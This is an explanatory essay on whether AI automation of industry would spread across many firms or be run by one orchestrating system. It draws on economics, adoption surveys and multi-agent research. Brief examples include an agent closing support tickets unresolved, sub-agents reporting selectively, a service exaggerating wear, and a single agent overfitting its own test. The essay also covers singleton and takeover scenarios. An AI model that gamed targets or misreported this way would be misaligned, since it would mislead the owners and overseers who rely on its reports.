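# Would AI-driven automation of industry be decentralised across many firms or run by one orchestrating system?

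## What separates decentralised automation from a single orchestrating system?

Industrial automation is the use of machines and control software to do production work that people would otherwise do. For most of its history, it covered physical steps such as cutting, welding and packing, while people decided what to make, what to buy and when to stop the line. AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision, could take over much of that decision-making too. This could happen in two broad ways. In decentralised automation, independently owned firms each decide separately to automate, and each directs its own systems. Under an orchestrating system, one AI system, or many copies acting on one plan, directs production across many workplaces or firms. Economists were already debating a version of this choice, between markets and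 central direction, in the 1930s.

### One industry, four arrangements

Take an industry of 100 factories that make electric pumps. Every factory relies on AI for scheduling, purchasing and maintenance. The same buildings and machines could sit inside any of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Ownership of plants | Direction of daily operations | Supply of AI models | Goals the systems pursue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
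| 100 owners, different AI systems | 100 owners | Each plant separately | Many suppliers | Vary with the owner and the model |
| 100 owners, copies of one model | 100 owners | Each plant separately | One supplier | Instructions vary; tendencies from training are common to all |
| One owner, locally run plants | One owner | 100 local managers | One supplier or many | The owner's targets, as each manager reads them |
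| One owner, AI directing every plant | One owner | One system | One supplier, or the owner itself | One plan |

Suppose 100 pump plants lose a large bearing supplier overnight. If each plant has a different owner and a different AI system, each searches for bearings separately; some pay more, some redesign the pump, and some cut output. If the owners all run copies of one model, they still search separately, but the copies reason alike and may all approach the same replacement supplier within the hour. If a single owner runs the plants through local managers, head office can ration the remaining stock, but each manager still decides how to use the ration. If one AI directs every plant, it makes one calculation for the whole industry, and any plant to which it allocates no bearings stands idle.

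The table's columns are four layers at which an automated industry can be concentrated. Ownership is the legal claim to the plants and their profits. Direction is the power to decide what each plant does day to day. Supply is the training of the models, which brings the power to change or withdraw them. Goals are what the systems work towards, which may differ from their instructions.

These layers can vary independently. An investment fund could own all 100 factories without directing any of them. Or 100 independent owners could subscribe to one scheduling service and let it set every plant's production, in which case an orchestrating system runs the industry although nobody owns more than one factory. The definition depends on what directs production, so the number of owners doesn't determine whether an industry is decentralised. An industry of 100 owners using copies of one model is harder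 to classify. It counts as decentralised as long as each copy serves its own owner's plan, though how independent such firms are is open to dispute.

### Why firms exist, and why knowledge is dispersed

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) helps explain why an industry might have 100 owners rather than one or ten thousand. A pump maker could in principle hire no welders and buy each weld on the market. It usually doesn't because of what economists now call transaction costs, the costs of finding out prices and of negotiating and concluding a contract for each exchange. Employment replaces these contracts with a single one, under which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. The employer can fill in the details later, which is useful when nobody can forecast what will need doing. One big firm does not carry on all production because direction has costs too. As a firm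 takes on more transactions, each further one tends to cost more to organise, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where people and machines are worth most. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving that transaction to the market or to another firm. Better communication can make firms larger or smaller. Coase's main text says the telephone makes them larger, but a footnote adds that it would make them smaller if it cut the cost of using markets by more than it cut the cost of organising. The same test applies to AI, and formal models of firm size are attempts to work out the result.

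Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave a different reason why central direction is difficult, which is that many decisions depend on local knowledge. All economic activity involves planning, he wrote, and the dispute is over whether one authority plans for the whole system or many people plan separately. (He called monopoly, where organised industries do the planning, a "halfway house".) Experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but a great deal of useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as an idle machine or surplus stock that could cover an interruption. Statistics lose this knowledge because compiling them lumps together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make the decisions that depend on it. That person also needs some news of the wider economy, which prices provide. When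 tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, and hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. The 100 pump makers would respond to the missing bearings in the same way.

According to Hayek, which system works better depends on whether it is easier to give a centre all the dispersed knowledge or to give individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. AI could make both easier. Writing in Project Syndicate in 2023, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubted that AI makes central planning workable, partly because Hayek had in mind knowledge that "cannot enter into statistics" and partly because markets create information as well as process it. The first point seems weaker than it was in 1945, because a plant full of cameras and sensors can send a centre far more than statistics. One would have to check plant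 by plant whether that includes what an experienced foreman knows. Acemoglu also worries about the supply layer, because markets may stay formally decentralised while a large share of humanity gets its information from the same model.

### The principal-agent problem

Delegating work also creates what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which the person acting for another may have different aims or know things the other does not. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) described an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. They divided its costs into three kinds. The owner of 100 locally run pump factories pays for audits and budget controls (monitoring), and the managers bear some expense to guarantee good conduct (bonding). The managers still make some decisions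 that leave the owner worse off than the best ones would have (residual loss). Jensen and Meckling tied this to the "separation of ownership and control" in large corporations, or, in the terms used here, the gap between the ownership layer and the direction layer. They also thought it made little sense to distinguish what is inside a firm from what is outside, since both consist of contracts. If they are right, we can't reliably tell who controls an industry by counting its firms.

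The problem arises partly because the principal may be unable to see what the agent does (hidden action) or to judge beforehand what sort of agent is on offer (hidden information). In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) applies both ideas to AI. LaCroix argues that an AI system, unlike a human manager with their own interests, has no inherent values, only the objectives its designers program. On this account, the trouble arises because no one can specify an objective completely and correctly. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" closes them unresolved. Similarly, a pump factory's AI told to maximise weekly output might put off maintenance.

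"Program" is probably too strong a word for how present systems get their objectives. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, stress that machine learning routinely leaves a system's goals opaque even to its builders. They compare a designer's training objective to an incomplete contract, which cannot cover every contingency, and conclude that AI agents optimise but nobody can be sure what they are optimising. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it intend, and those people may disagree. LaCroix treats such disagreement as a separate source of misalignment. An AI that serves the owner of the pump factories perfectly may still serve the workers, the customers or the people living downstream poorly.

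A single orchestrating system can still involve delegation among many parties, depending on how engineers build it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) finds both conditions for an agency problem in systems where AI agents pass tasks to other AI agents: sub-agents hold private information that is costly to observe, and their goals can diverge from the principal's. A sub-agent in charge of one plant could report selectively to the agent above it, much as a human manager might. An owner who replaces 100 managers with one AI therefore exchanges 100 agency problems for one very large one, and may also create a hundred more between the AI and its sub-agents, which are harder to see.

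### Unipolar, multipolar and singleton

At the global scale, the distinction is between a unipolar world, which has one dominant actor or system, and a multipolar world, which has several of comparable power. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, applies these terms to superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human actor. In a unipolar outcome one superintelligence shapes the future, and in a multipolar outcome several do, by cooperating or fighting. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing systems from a world of almost uncountably many, and treats the range as a sliding scale. Game theory is suited to analysing a few systems, while the tools of economics and evolution are suited to analysing very many.

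*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a related term, "singleton", as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It need not be one machine, or a machine at all, since a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could qualify. Bostrom also says a singleton could form without anyone setting it up, if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. In that case, shared goals would be enough to create a singleton, regardless of who owned the factories.

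None of the four pump industries is a singleton. Even where one AI directs every plant, it does not direct the steel mills or the customers, and a government can close it down. An orchestrating system would be a candidate only if it reached far beyond one industry and nobody was left who could overrule it. A singleton could also exist while industry stays decentralised. Bostrom describes a superintelligent singleton that merely enforces certain background conditions and is almost undetectable in daily life. Under it, the pump industry could keep its 100 owners and their disputes.

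### What this has to do with catastrophe

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, for example several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order. Concentrated control of industry is not itself a catastrophe, and one could still happen if control were spread across many firms. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an account of disaster through concentrated power has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The organisation of industry matters here mainly because it changes those means of correction.

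One difference is who can stop the system. If one AI directs all 100 plants, switching it off stops them all, provided that its owner or a regulator still can do so and that the country can do without pumps in the meantime. With 100 owners, each can halt their own factory, but the orders go to the other 99. The 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* compares such a process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them; changing the whole group's mind can be easier than changing one member's. The essay warns that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may leave the competitive pressure intact. Rivals are also a safeguard, however. As Bostrom notes, when one state goes badly wrong, others can overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants,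 and none of that protection exists inside a bad singleton.

The relative safety of the two arrangements also depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. If any one AI system has a 1 per cent chance of failing dangerously in a given year, then a single system running all 100 plants in an industry has a 1 per cent chance of a failure that hits every plant. If 100 independent systems run the industry instead, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, while the chance that all of them fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. So 100 systems are much more dangerous than one if a single failure is enough for disaster, and much safer if disaster takes many. But if the systems are copies of one model, faults in that model make them fail together (a correlated failure), and to that extent the 100 systems count as one.

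Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein run a similar thought experiment with alignment, in which each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. In a unipolar outcome, there is a 10 per cent chance that the single system shares them, whereas in a large multipolar population about a tenth of the systems will. They tentatively prefer the multipolar outcome, but admit that persistent conflict among the systems, with humans as bystanders, could reverse that judgement. Their preference also assumes that each system's chance of alignment is independent of the others' and that the aligned tenth could protect people. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that such protection depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and that if attack does, one misaligned system can do immense damage whatever the others are like.

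Decentralised and single-system automation also differ in who can be held liable for harm and who can fix its cause. Chin separates risks that come from a single AI agent from those that arise when several interact and nobody can trace the harm to one of them. If 100 purchasing systems bid up the price of scarce bearings until waterworks can no longer afford spare pumps, each system has done something ordinary. A single owner would be easier to identify, but may not be liable either. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems impose liability for conduct the defendant could neither foresee nor control. They discuss a rule requiring every AI agent that enters a contract to be registered to a person or firm that answers for all its actions. They also consider making the AI agent a legal person, with assets that a court can seize. Either rule might get a waterworks its money back, but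 repair needs somebody who can change the model. Where 100 owners run copies of one model, that is the supplier, with whom the waterworks has no contract.

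## How does automation spread when each firm decides for itself?

When an industry has many independent owners, automation spreads one purchase at a time. A pump factory's manager who is considering a welding robot compares its cost with the cost of having people do the task, which covers wages, training and replacing those who leave. The robot's cost includes its price and upkeep, along with some expenses that are easier to overlook. One is integration, which means fitting the robot into the plant, connecting it to the conveyor and the ordering software, and teaching the staff to work beside it. The factory also loses output whenever the robot breaks down, and may have to pay if it injures someone or welds a large batch of pumps badly. The manager divides the outlay by the yearly saving to get the payback time, the number of years the robot takes to cover its cost. The factory keeps its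 welders if the payback time is longer than the owner is willing to wait.

Suppose a robot cell (a robot with its tools and safety fence) costs $100,000, needs $10,000 of upkeep a year and replaces $40,000 of yearly wages per shift. A factory that works one shift saves $30,000 a year and gets its money back in about 3.3 years. One that works three shifts saves $110,000 a year from the same machine and gets its money back in about 11 months. This assumes upkeep stays the same when the robot runs all night. If it tripled, payback would take 13 months. The last column below adds $50,000 for integration and $5,000 a year for stoppages and insurance.

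| Shifts worked | Yearly wages replaced | Yearly saving after upkeep | Payback on the cell alone | Payback with the added costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $40,000 | $30,000 | 3.3 years | 6 years |
| Two | $80,000 | $70,000 | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |
| Three | $120,000 | $110,000 | 11 months | 1.4 years |

Counting the full costs, an owner who wants the money back within two years would buy the cell only for a three-shift factory. Wages matter as much as shifts. Where a welder earns $10,000 a year, upkeep uses up everything the cell saves on one shift, so the cell never pays back. A machine that is standard in one town can therefore be a bad investment in the next. Payback is also a crude test because it ignores what the machine saves afterwards. Over ten years, a one-shift factory with higher wages would save $300,000 from a $100,000 cell, but a manager with a two-year limit would still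 turn it down.

AI software shifts the upfront cost from machinery to integration. Training a model is expensive but copying it costs little, as Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy*, so a supplier can rent it out cheaply. Suppose a purchasing system rents for $10,000 a year and replaces $40,000 a year of clerical work, but connecting it to the factory's records and suppliers costs $60,000. With no machine to buy, that $60,000 is the entire upfront cost, and the net saving of $30,000 a year repays it in two years.

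When each factory decides for itself what automation to buy, ownership and daily management stay with the separate factories, although 100 managers making their own calculations could still end up renting the same AI model.

### Why holdouts follow

When rivals automate, a factory can become unprofitable even if its own costs stay the same. Suppose that pumps sell for $100, that every factory makes them for $96, and that a three-shift factory makes 20,000 a year. The robot cell saves that factory $110,000 a year. The machine itself costs $10,000 a year when its price is spread over ten years, so the net saving, before integration costs, is $5 a pump. The first factories to buy the cell now earn $9 a pump instead of $4. Some of them will cut prices to win orders, and once enough do, the price may settle at $95. Adopters then earn $4 a pump again, customers pay $5 less, and a factory without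 the cell loses $1 on every pump.

The cell saves the same amount whatever pumps sell for, so the holdout's payback time has not changed. But doing nothing used to bring a modest profit and now brings a loss. A one-shift factory making a third as many pumps would save only $3 a pump, which would cut its cost to $93 and leave it earning $2. Its manager may have rejected a payback of 3.3 years when pumps sold for $100. At $95, the manager has to buy the cell, sell the factory or close it. Some holdouts will close, because a factory that is losing money has trouble borrowing $100,000. Competition can therefore reduce the number of owners as it spreads the machines.

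Competitive pressure to automate is stronger when firms pass more of their savings on to customers through lower prices. A factory with a patent, a long contract or no rival within trucking distance can put off automating for years. A factory could also gain an advantage over its rivals by dropping human checks that they still pay for.

Nobody has to plan the total number of robots. If all 100 factories want a cell at once, the makers run short and raise the price, say to $130,000. Payback rises to about 1.2 years for the three-shift factories, which buy anyway, and to 4.3 years for the one-shift factories, more of which wait. The robots go first to the plants that save most with them, and no manager needs to know how many the others have ordered, much as Hayek's tin users did not need to know about the mine. But nobody checks that the total makes sense, and several factories may expand in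 the hope of winning the same customers.

Governments can change these payback periods without running any factories. China has put robotics at the centre of its industrial plan for 2026 to 2030, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). If such a plan included a subsidy of $40,000 per cell, the one-shift payback period on the cell alone would fall to two years. Each factory would still decide whether to buy a cell and direct the robot afterwards.

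### How many firms have bought

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample is about 1.2 million businesses, covering employers of every size outside farming. The Bureau splits it into six panels, and each firm answers once every 12 weeks for a year. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), only about 10 per cent responded when the survey included a special set of AI questions between November 2025 and February 2026. That was still about 117,000 firms, but the estimates could be skewed if AI users are more likely than others to reply.

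The share of U.S. firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent by October 4, 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share for the two weeks to November 1 was 25.0 per cent, but by then an executive order had led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. An earlier change in wording had a larger effect on the figures. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, puts the last figures on the old question at about 10 per cent and the first on the new one at about 18. Most of that jump came from the wording, so a chart that joins the two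 series overstates the growth in AI use.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 and found AI use at 40.7 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees and 33.5 per cent of those with 100 to 249. Below 50 employees, size makes little difference, and firms with one to four people (23.3 per cent) were slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen. Use varies just as widely between sectors. For early May, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 39.7 per cent for the information sector (which includes software and publishing), 33.9 per cent for finance and insurance, and around 14 per cent for retail.

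Firms have been fairly good at forecasting their own AI adoption at least six months ahead. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent planned to be using AI within six months, and the actual rate matched that by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the spring of 2026, firms' answers implied a rate of about 22 per cent by the autumn, and the actual rate passed that in August. So far, AI seems to be spreading through many firms carrying out separate plans, roughly on time or a little early.

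Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, surveys businesses with ten or more employees. The share using AI rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2025, when it was 42 per cent in Denmark and 5.2 per cent in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) found that small and medium-sized firms were behind large ones in every country studied. The European and American percentages are not directly comparable, because Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms and asks different questions.

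Robots are counted separately from AI because many of them repeat a fixed program and involve no AI. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reported a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones, 11 per cent more than the year before. The total grew by only about 400,000, so perhaps a third of the new robots replaced old ones. At 9 per cent a year, the number of industrial robots would double about every eight years. China's factories have about 2 million. Sales of professional service robots, which work mainly outside factories, grew faster, by 24 per cent to almost 250,000, with transport and logistics the largest use.

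### Trying AI and handing work over to it

The Census Bureau's survey counts a firm as an AI user if it used AI even once in two weeks for any purpose, which is far short of letting AI run a production line. Bonney and colleagues found that the most common uses among American adopters were sales and marketing (52 per cent), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent). Production, distribution and sourcing, which make up most of a pump factory's work, were the functions least likely to involve AI. More than half of adopters used it in three functions or fewer. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and among adopters that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number.

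European manufacturers look much the same. Drawing on Eurostat data, Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers using AI applied it most often to marketing and sales (30.4 per cent) and to administration (27.1 per cent). In Ireland, 7.8 per cent of all enterprises used AI for administration in 2025, 3.3 per cent for production processes and 1.5 per cent for logistics, according to the Central Statistics Office.

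Evidence on who makes the decisions is scarcer. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) summarises an EU survey that put this question to small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "mid-caps". The 42 per cent in the title covers both AI and algorithmic management, which is software that helps managers assign tasks, plan shifts or judge performance. Some 30 per cent of firms used such tools for logistics, planning and scheduling, so the software already helps direct work. But 90 per cent of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automatic. These are firms' own descriptions, and a manager who approves every schedule the software proposes would presumably still count as the decision-maker.

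Firms handed physical steps to machines long ago and on a huge scale, since a robot can weld without someone guiding each weld. People still make most of the decisions about what to weld, when and for whom.

The effects on jobs and costs are correspondingly small. In the Census Bureau's latest supplement, 2.3 per cent of firms said AI had increased their employment over six months, 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it, and 95.7 per cent reported no change, as Tabarrok notes. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found AI in use at 69 per cent of firms. That is far above the Census Bureau's figure, which suggests that the results depend heavily on who is asked and how. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and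 on average executives predicted a productivity gain of just 1.4 per cent over the next three.

Competition cannot force a holdout factory to adopt AI until AI has lowered its rivals' costs, and at most firms it apparently had not done so by early 2026. The pressure may be greater where firms have adopted AI more extensively. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms using AI in more functions and tasks, and investing more in it, also do better commercially. This is only a correlation, and successful firms have more money to spend on AI. The paper's regressions also link job cuts to wider use across functions and to spending on operations. Once both are accounted for, workers' use of AI in their own tasks has no significant link to cuts. This suggests that AI starts to replace labour when a firm reorganises around it, and that giving employees a chatbot does little to replace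 it.

### What sets the pace?

If reorganisation is the slow part, better AI may not speed up automation much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, though they also ask whether trials could be made faster. Two of them had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a transformative technology like electricity and the internet rather than a separate species.

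The writer Gwern argues in the *‘tech economics’ directory* that organisations are slow to change because they are built around human workers and have to be redesigned before they can exploit machines. Otherwise they end up with oddities such as robotic process automation, software that works through screens and forms designed for a clerk. A pump factory might similarly use AI to write the emails in which its purchasing and scheduling departments argue over stock, when a redesign could remove the need to argue. Gwern also argues that the unused potential builds up and that a crisis can release it suddenly. If that is right, slow adoption so far is weak evidence that adoption will stay slow.

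The main reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that AI can do the integration work itself. In the EU survey, half of firms named high investment costs as a barrier to AI, 49 per cent named legal uncertainty and 48 per cent named a lack of expertise. Cheap, capable AI engineers could reduce the investment costs and largely remove the lack of expertise, but not the legal uncertainty.

The best evidence for this reply comes from software. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) by Engineer's Codex. One engineer did most of GitHub's rebuild with a team's support, and the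 AI bill was about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Integration often consists of jobs like these, which firms used to put off for years.

A rewrite is an unusually favourable case, however. The old program defines what the new one should do, so engineers can run both and compare the results as often as they like, at almost no cost. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like this, where success is easy to verify, and on open-ended ones. In their own tests of open-ended work, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Fitting AI into a pump factory involves both kinds of task. Engineers can easily check that the purchasing system reads the stock records correctly. It is harder to verify whether the system should drop a supplier that is often late but once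 kept the plant running through a shortage, and engineers can't let the factory fail repeatedly to find out.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of integration by nine-tenths. The purchasing system then costs $6,000 to install instead of $60,000, and pays for itself in about ten weeks instead of two years. For the one-shift robot cell, integration costs $5,000 instead of $50,000, but the payback time, allowing for stoppages and insurance, falls only from 6 years to 4.2, because the factory still has to buy the robot. On these assumptions, cheap integration would spread AI through offices very quickly and through workshops a good deal more slowly, unless robots also became cheaper.

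Automation may spread without existing firms reorganising if new firms replace them. Zeytoon-Nejad treats AI as the latest wave of the economist Joseph Schumpeter's "creative destruction", in which new firms and methods displace old ones. A pump maker that starts out with AI doing its purchasing and scheduling has no departments to merge or clerks to retrain. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use among younger firms, which fits this account. Still, a new pump maker needs a building, machines, permits and customers who trust its pumps, and AI can more easily reduce the paperwork for these than the time it takes to get them.

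## Would industrial AI be many specialised services or one general system?

A pump maker that wants AI to handle purchasing, scheduling and maintenance could install a separate program for each job, or give all three to one general system with the factory's profit as its target. The choice affects two of the four layers: direction, because a general system could itself weigh a delayed repair against a late order, and goals, because three programs would have three narrow targets instead of one broad one. If narrow programs work better even inside a single factory, there is little reason to build one system to run a hundred. If the general system works better, the same advantages might help it spread to other factories.

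### AI as a collection of services

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI would advance as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task. For example, a translation system's job ends once it has translated the text, so it could have vast knowledge of chemistry and history without needing a long-term plan. Drexler contrasted this with the usual picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which a single agent learns almost anything, improves itself and pursues goals in the wider world.

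A collection of narrow services can still be general if one of them develops new ones. Suppose a pump factory has no program that detects worn seals. A development service would interpret the manager's request, ask for clarification, build and test a detector, and upgrade it after a few months of use. The detector itself could not build anything. AI research also consists of tasks that AI can take over one at a time, so such services could speed up progress in AI without any program rewriting itself. Drexler concluded that AGI agents offer "no compelling value". Buyers want spacecraft designs or medical care, which services could supply, and engineers can test each service separately or use a competing one to check its work.

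Drexler also expected people to keep making strategic decisions. Software can steer a vehicle or launch a defensive missile faster than a person could, but a board has time to consider a ten-year investment plan, and an AI able to pick an excellent plan could instead give the board several to choose from.

None of this rules out powerful agents. Drexler thought people would probably build them unless someone actively prevented it, and warned that connected services might begin to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. The services model also does not require many suppliers. Drexler considered it compatible with strong centralisation of AI development, and one of its advantages favours centralisation. A developer can pool experience from every place its products run, as makers of self-driving cars can, so a supplier with seal detectors in 60 factories would learn about leaks much faster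 than a supplier with detectors in one.

### How many tasks belong together?

The economist Robin Hanson took up Drexler's model in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. A "lump" is a group of tasks that one service can perform much more efficiently than several could. Asking how large these lumps will be resembles Coase's question of why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Hanson argues that a firm should make something itself if it must be closely coordinated with the firm's core decisions or would be hard to describe in a contract, and that otherwise smaller firms are usually more efficient. On this view, a pump factory might want one system for scheduling and maintenance, since every repair stops a production line, but it could buy translations of its manuals from any supplier.

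Hanson compares fears of one all-embracing AI to Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would dominate each industry and that the monopolists would then merge into a few giants. Most scholars no longer expect firms to grow that large, even without regulation. Hanson sees the same error among novice programmers, who overestimate how easily they can write a large program without dividing it into parts.

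The critics whom Hanson quotes expect broader systems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that services would come first but that a single agent would later outperform them at most tasks. He pointed out that in computer vision and language, systems that learned to go from raw input to final answer had beaten systems that engineers assembled from parts. Another critic argued that merging services is more efficient if many of them need similar abilities. For example, a program that reads complaints, one that checks invoices and one that negotiates with suppliers all need to handle ordinary language and basic facts about products such as pumps. Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that broader ones would need more.

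The comparison with monopoly applies better to who owns factories than to how many tasks one program can do. A firm has to hire and supervise more people to enter a second line of business, but a model can learn a second task without extra staff, and its supplier can copy both skills together at almost no cost. The failure of Marx's forecast is therefore weak evidence about how many jobs one model can do, but better evidence about whether one company will supply everybody.

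### Tools, agents and conflicts of interest

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* disputes a different part of the case for limited AI. A tool AI works out the best action and displays it, as a map application displays a route, while an agent AI also takes the action. Gwern expects agents to win, partly because people slow tools down. If software takes an hour to work out a purchase order and a manager takes another hour to approve it, faster software can at most double the speed of ordering. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 players were increasingly losing through human mistakes.

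Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to calculate. A maintenance agent that can slow a pump for a minute and listen for a change in the noise will probably learn more than a tool given a fixed recording. An agent can also refrain from acting, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as the tool. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may delay the use of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will persist.

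This is a good argument for letting software act, but it doesn't show that one agent should do everything. Drexler's services include agents with bounded tasks, and 100 factories could each run several such agents without following a common plan.

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) and the discussion beneath it give a reason to prefer a single system: services with separate targets recreate the principal-agent problem. A maintenance service optimised to prevent breakdowns may exaggerate the wear on a bearing, and a scheduling service optimised for output may discount the warning. Copies of one AGI would have the same or nearly the same values, so they could ask each other for honest information. Dai therefore expected competition to push the economy from services towards AGI, and applied the same reasoning to the size of firms.

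Shah answered that values are only part of the difficulty. In the large companies where Shah had worked, the trouble was that the company's plan was too big and complicated for anyone to understand easily, and perfectly loyal copies would still have to spend time explaining it to each other. Shah later agreed that conflicting interests are probably the larger problem. But whether Dai's remedy works depends on what the copies are for. Two copies inside one factory can share everything, but if one copy buys bearings for the factory and another sells them for the bearing maker, neither owner wants them to be frank about prices.

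### One agent against a team

Engineers can now build both arrangements from the same model and compare them. A single agent is usually one instance of a model, meaning a running copy with its own instructions and working memory. A team is several instances that divide the work, compare answers or check each other. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with equal computing budgets. The teams' results ranged from 80.8 per cent better than a single agent's, on financial analysis that divided neatly, to 70 per cent worse, on planning in which each step depended on earlier ones. Using a team also tended to reduce performance when a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a task.

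The models in that study are now old, but tests from the second half of 2026 still show large differences between tasks. Anchan and Sen (2026) offer an explanation in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. An agent that works alone has to keep rereading its record, and its accuracy falls as the record grows. Each member of a team can start with a fresh record, but information may get lost whenever one member briefs the next. Dividing the work is worthwhile when the errors it avoids outweigh the errors it adds.

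Their illustration is an agent that checks a ledger. Suppose that each transaction adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an error on the next one, and that each handover to a fresh agent adds about 2 points. From the 12th transaction onwards, the single agent's extra risk is greater than the risk from a handover, after allowing for the length of the handover note. But because the single agent has a lower risk on the earlier transactions, a team that uses a new agent for every transaction is the better choice only when the ledger has at least 22 transactions.

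Anchan and Sen then ran a real test with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Two systems worked through the same 100 ledgers at each ledger length. Some transactions reversed or released earlier ones and identified them only by number, so the agent had to remember the amounts. One system kept a single conversation throughout, while the other started a fresh agent every five transactions and passed it a short note.

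| Transactions in the ledger | Single agent: final balance correct | Fresh agent every five transactions: final balance correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The team did better than the single agent at every length, but a stock ledger that is wrong nine times in ten is still too inaccurate for a factory to use. The single agent failed on 2.7 per cent of steps when its record was short and on 71 per cent when it was longest. A stronger model would presumably get worse more slowly as its record grew, and on Anchan and Sen's account that would move the break-even point to longer jobs. The case for dividing work may therefore weaken as models improve.

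Teams have another advantage when a problem has many possible solutions. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), giving a single agent 12 hours instead of 6 raised its average score on one machine-learning task only from 52.0 to 52.7. At the same cost, two agents working 6 hours each tried two approaches and raised the average by 5.4 points. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) compared a team with a single agent, both running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. After each spent $300 on tuning software for an AI chip, the single agent reached 1.65 times the starting performance and the team reached 2.13 times. On another tuning job, their results were close after $200. By then the single agent was mostly making small adjustments that helped more on its own test than on other workloads.

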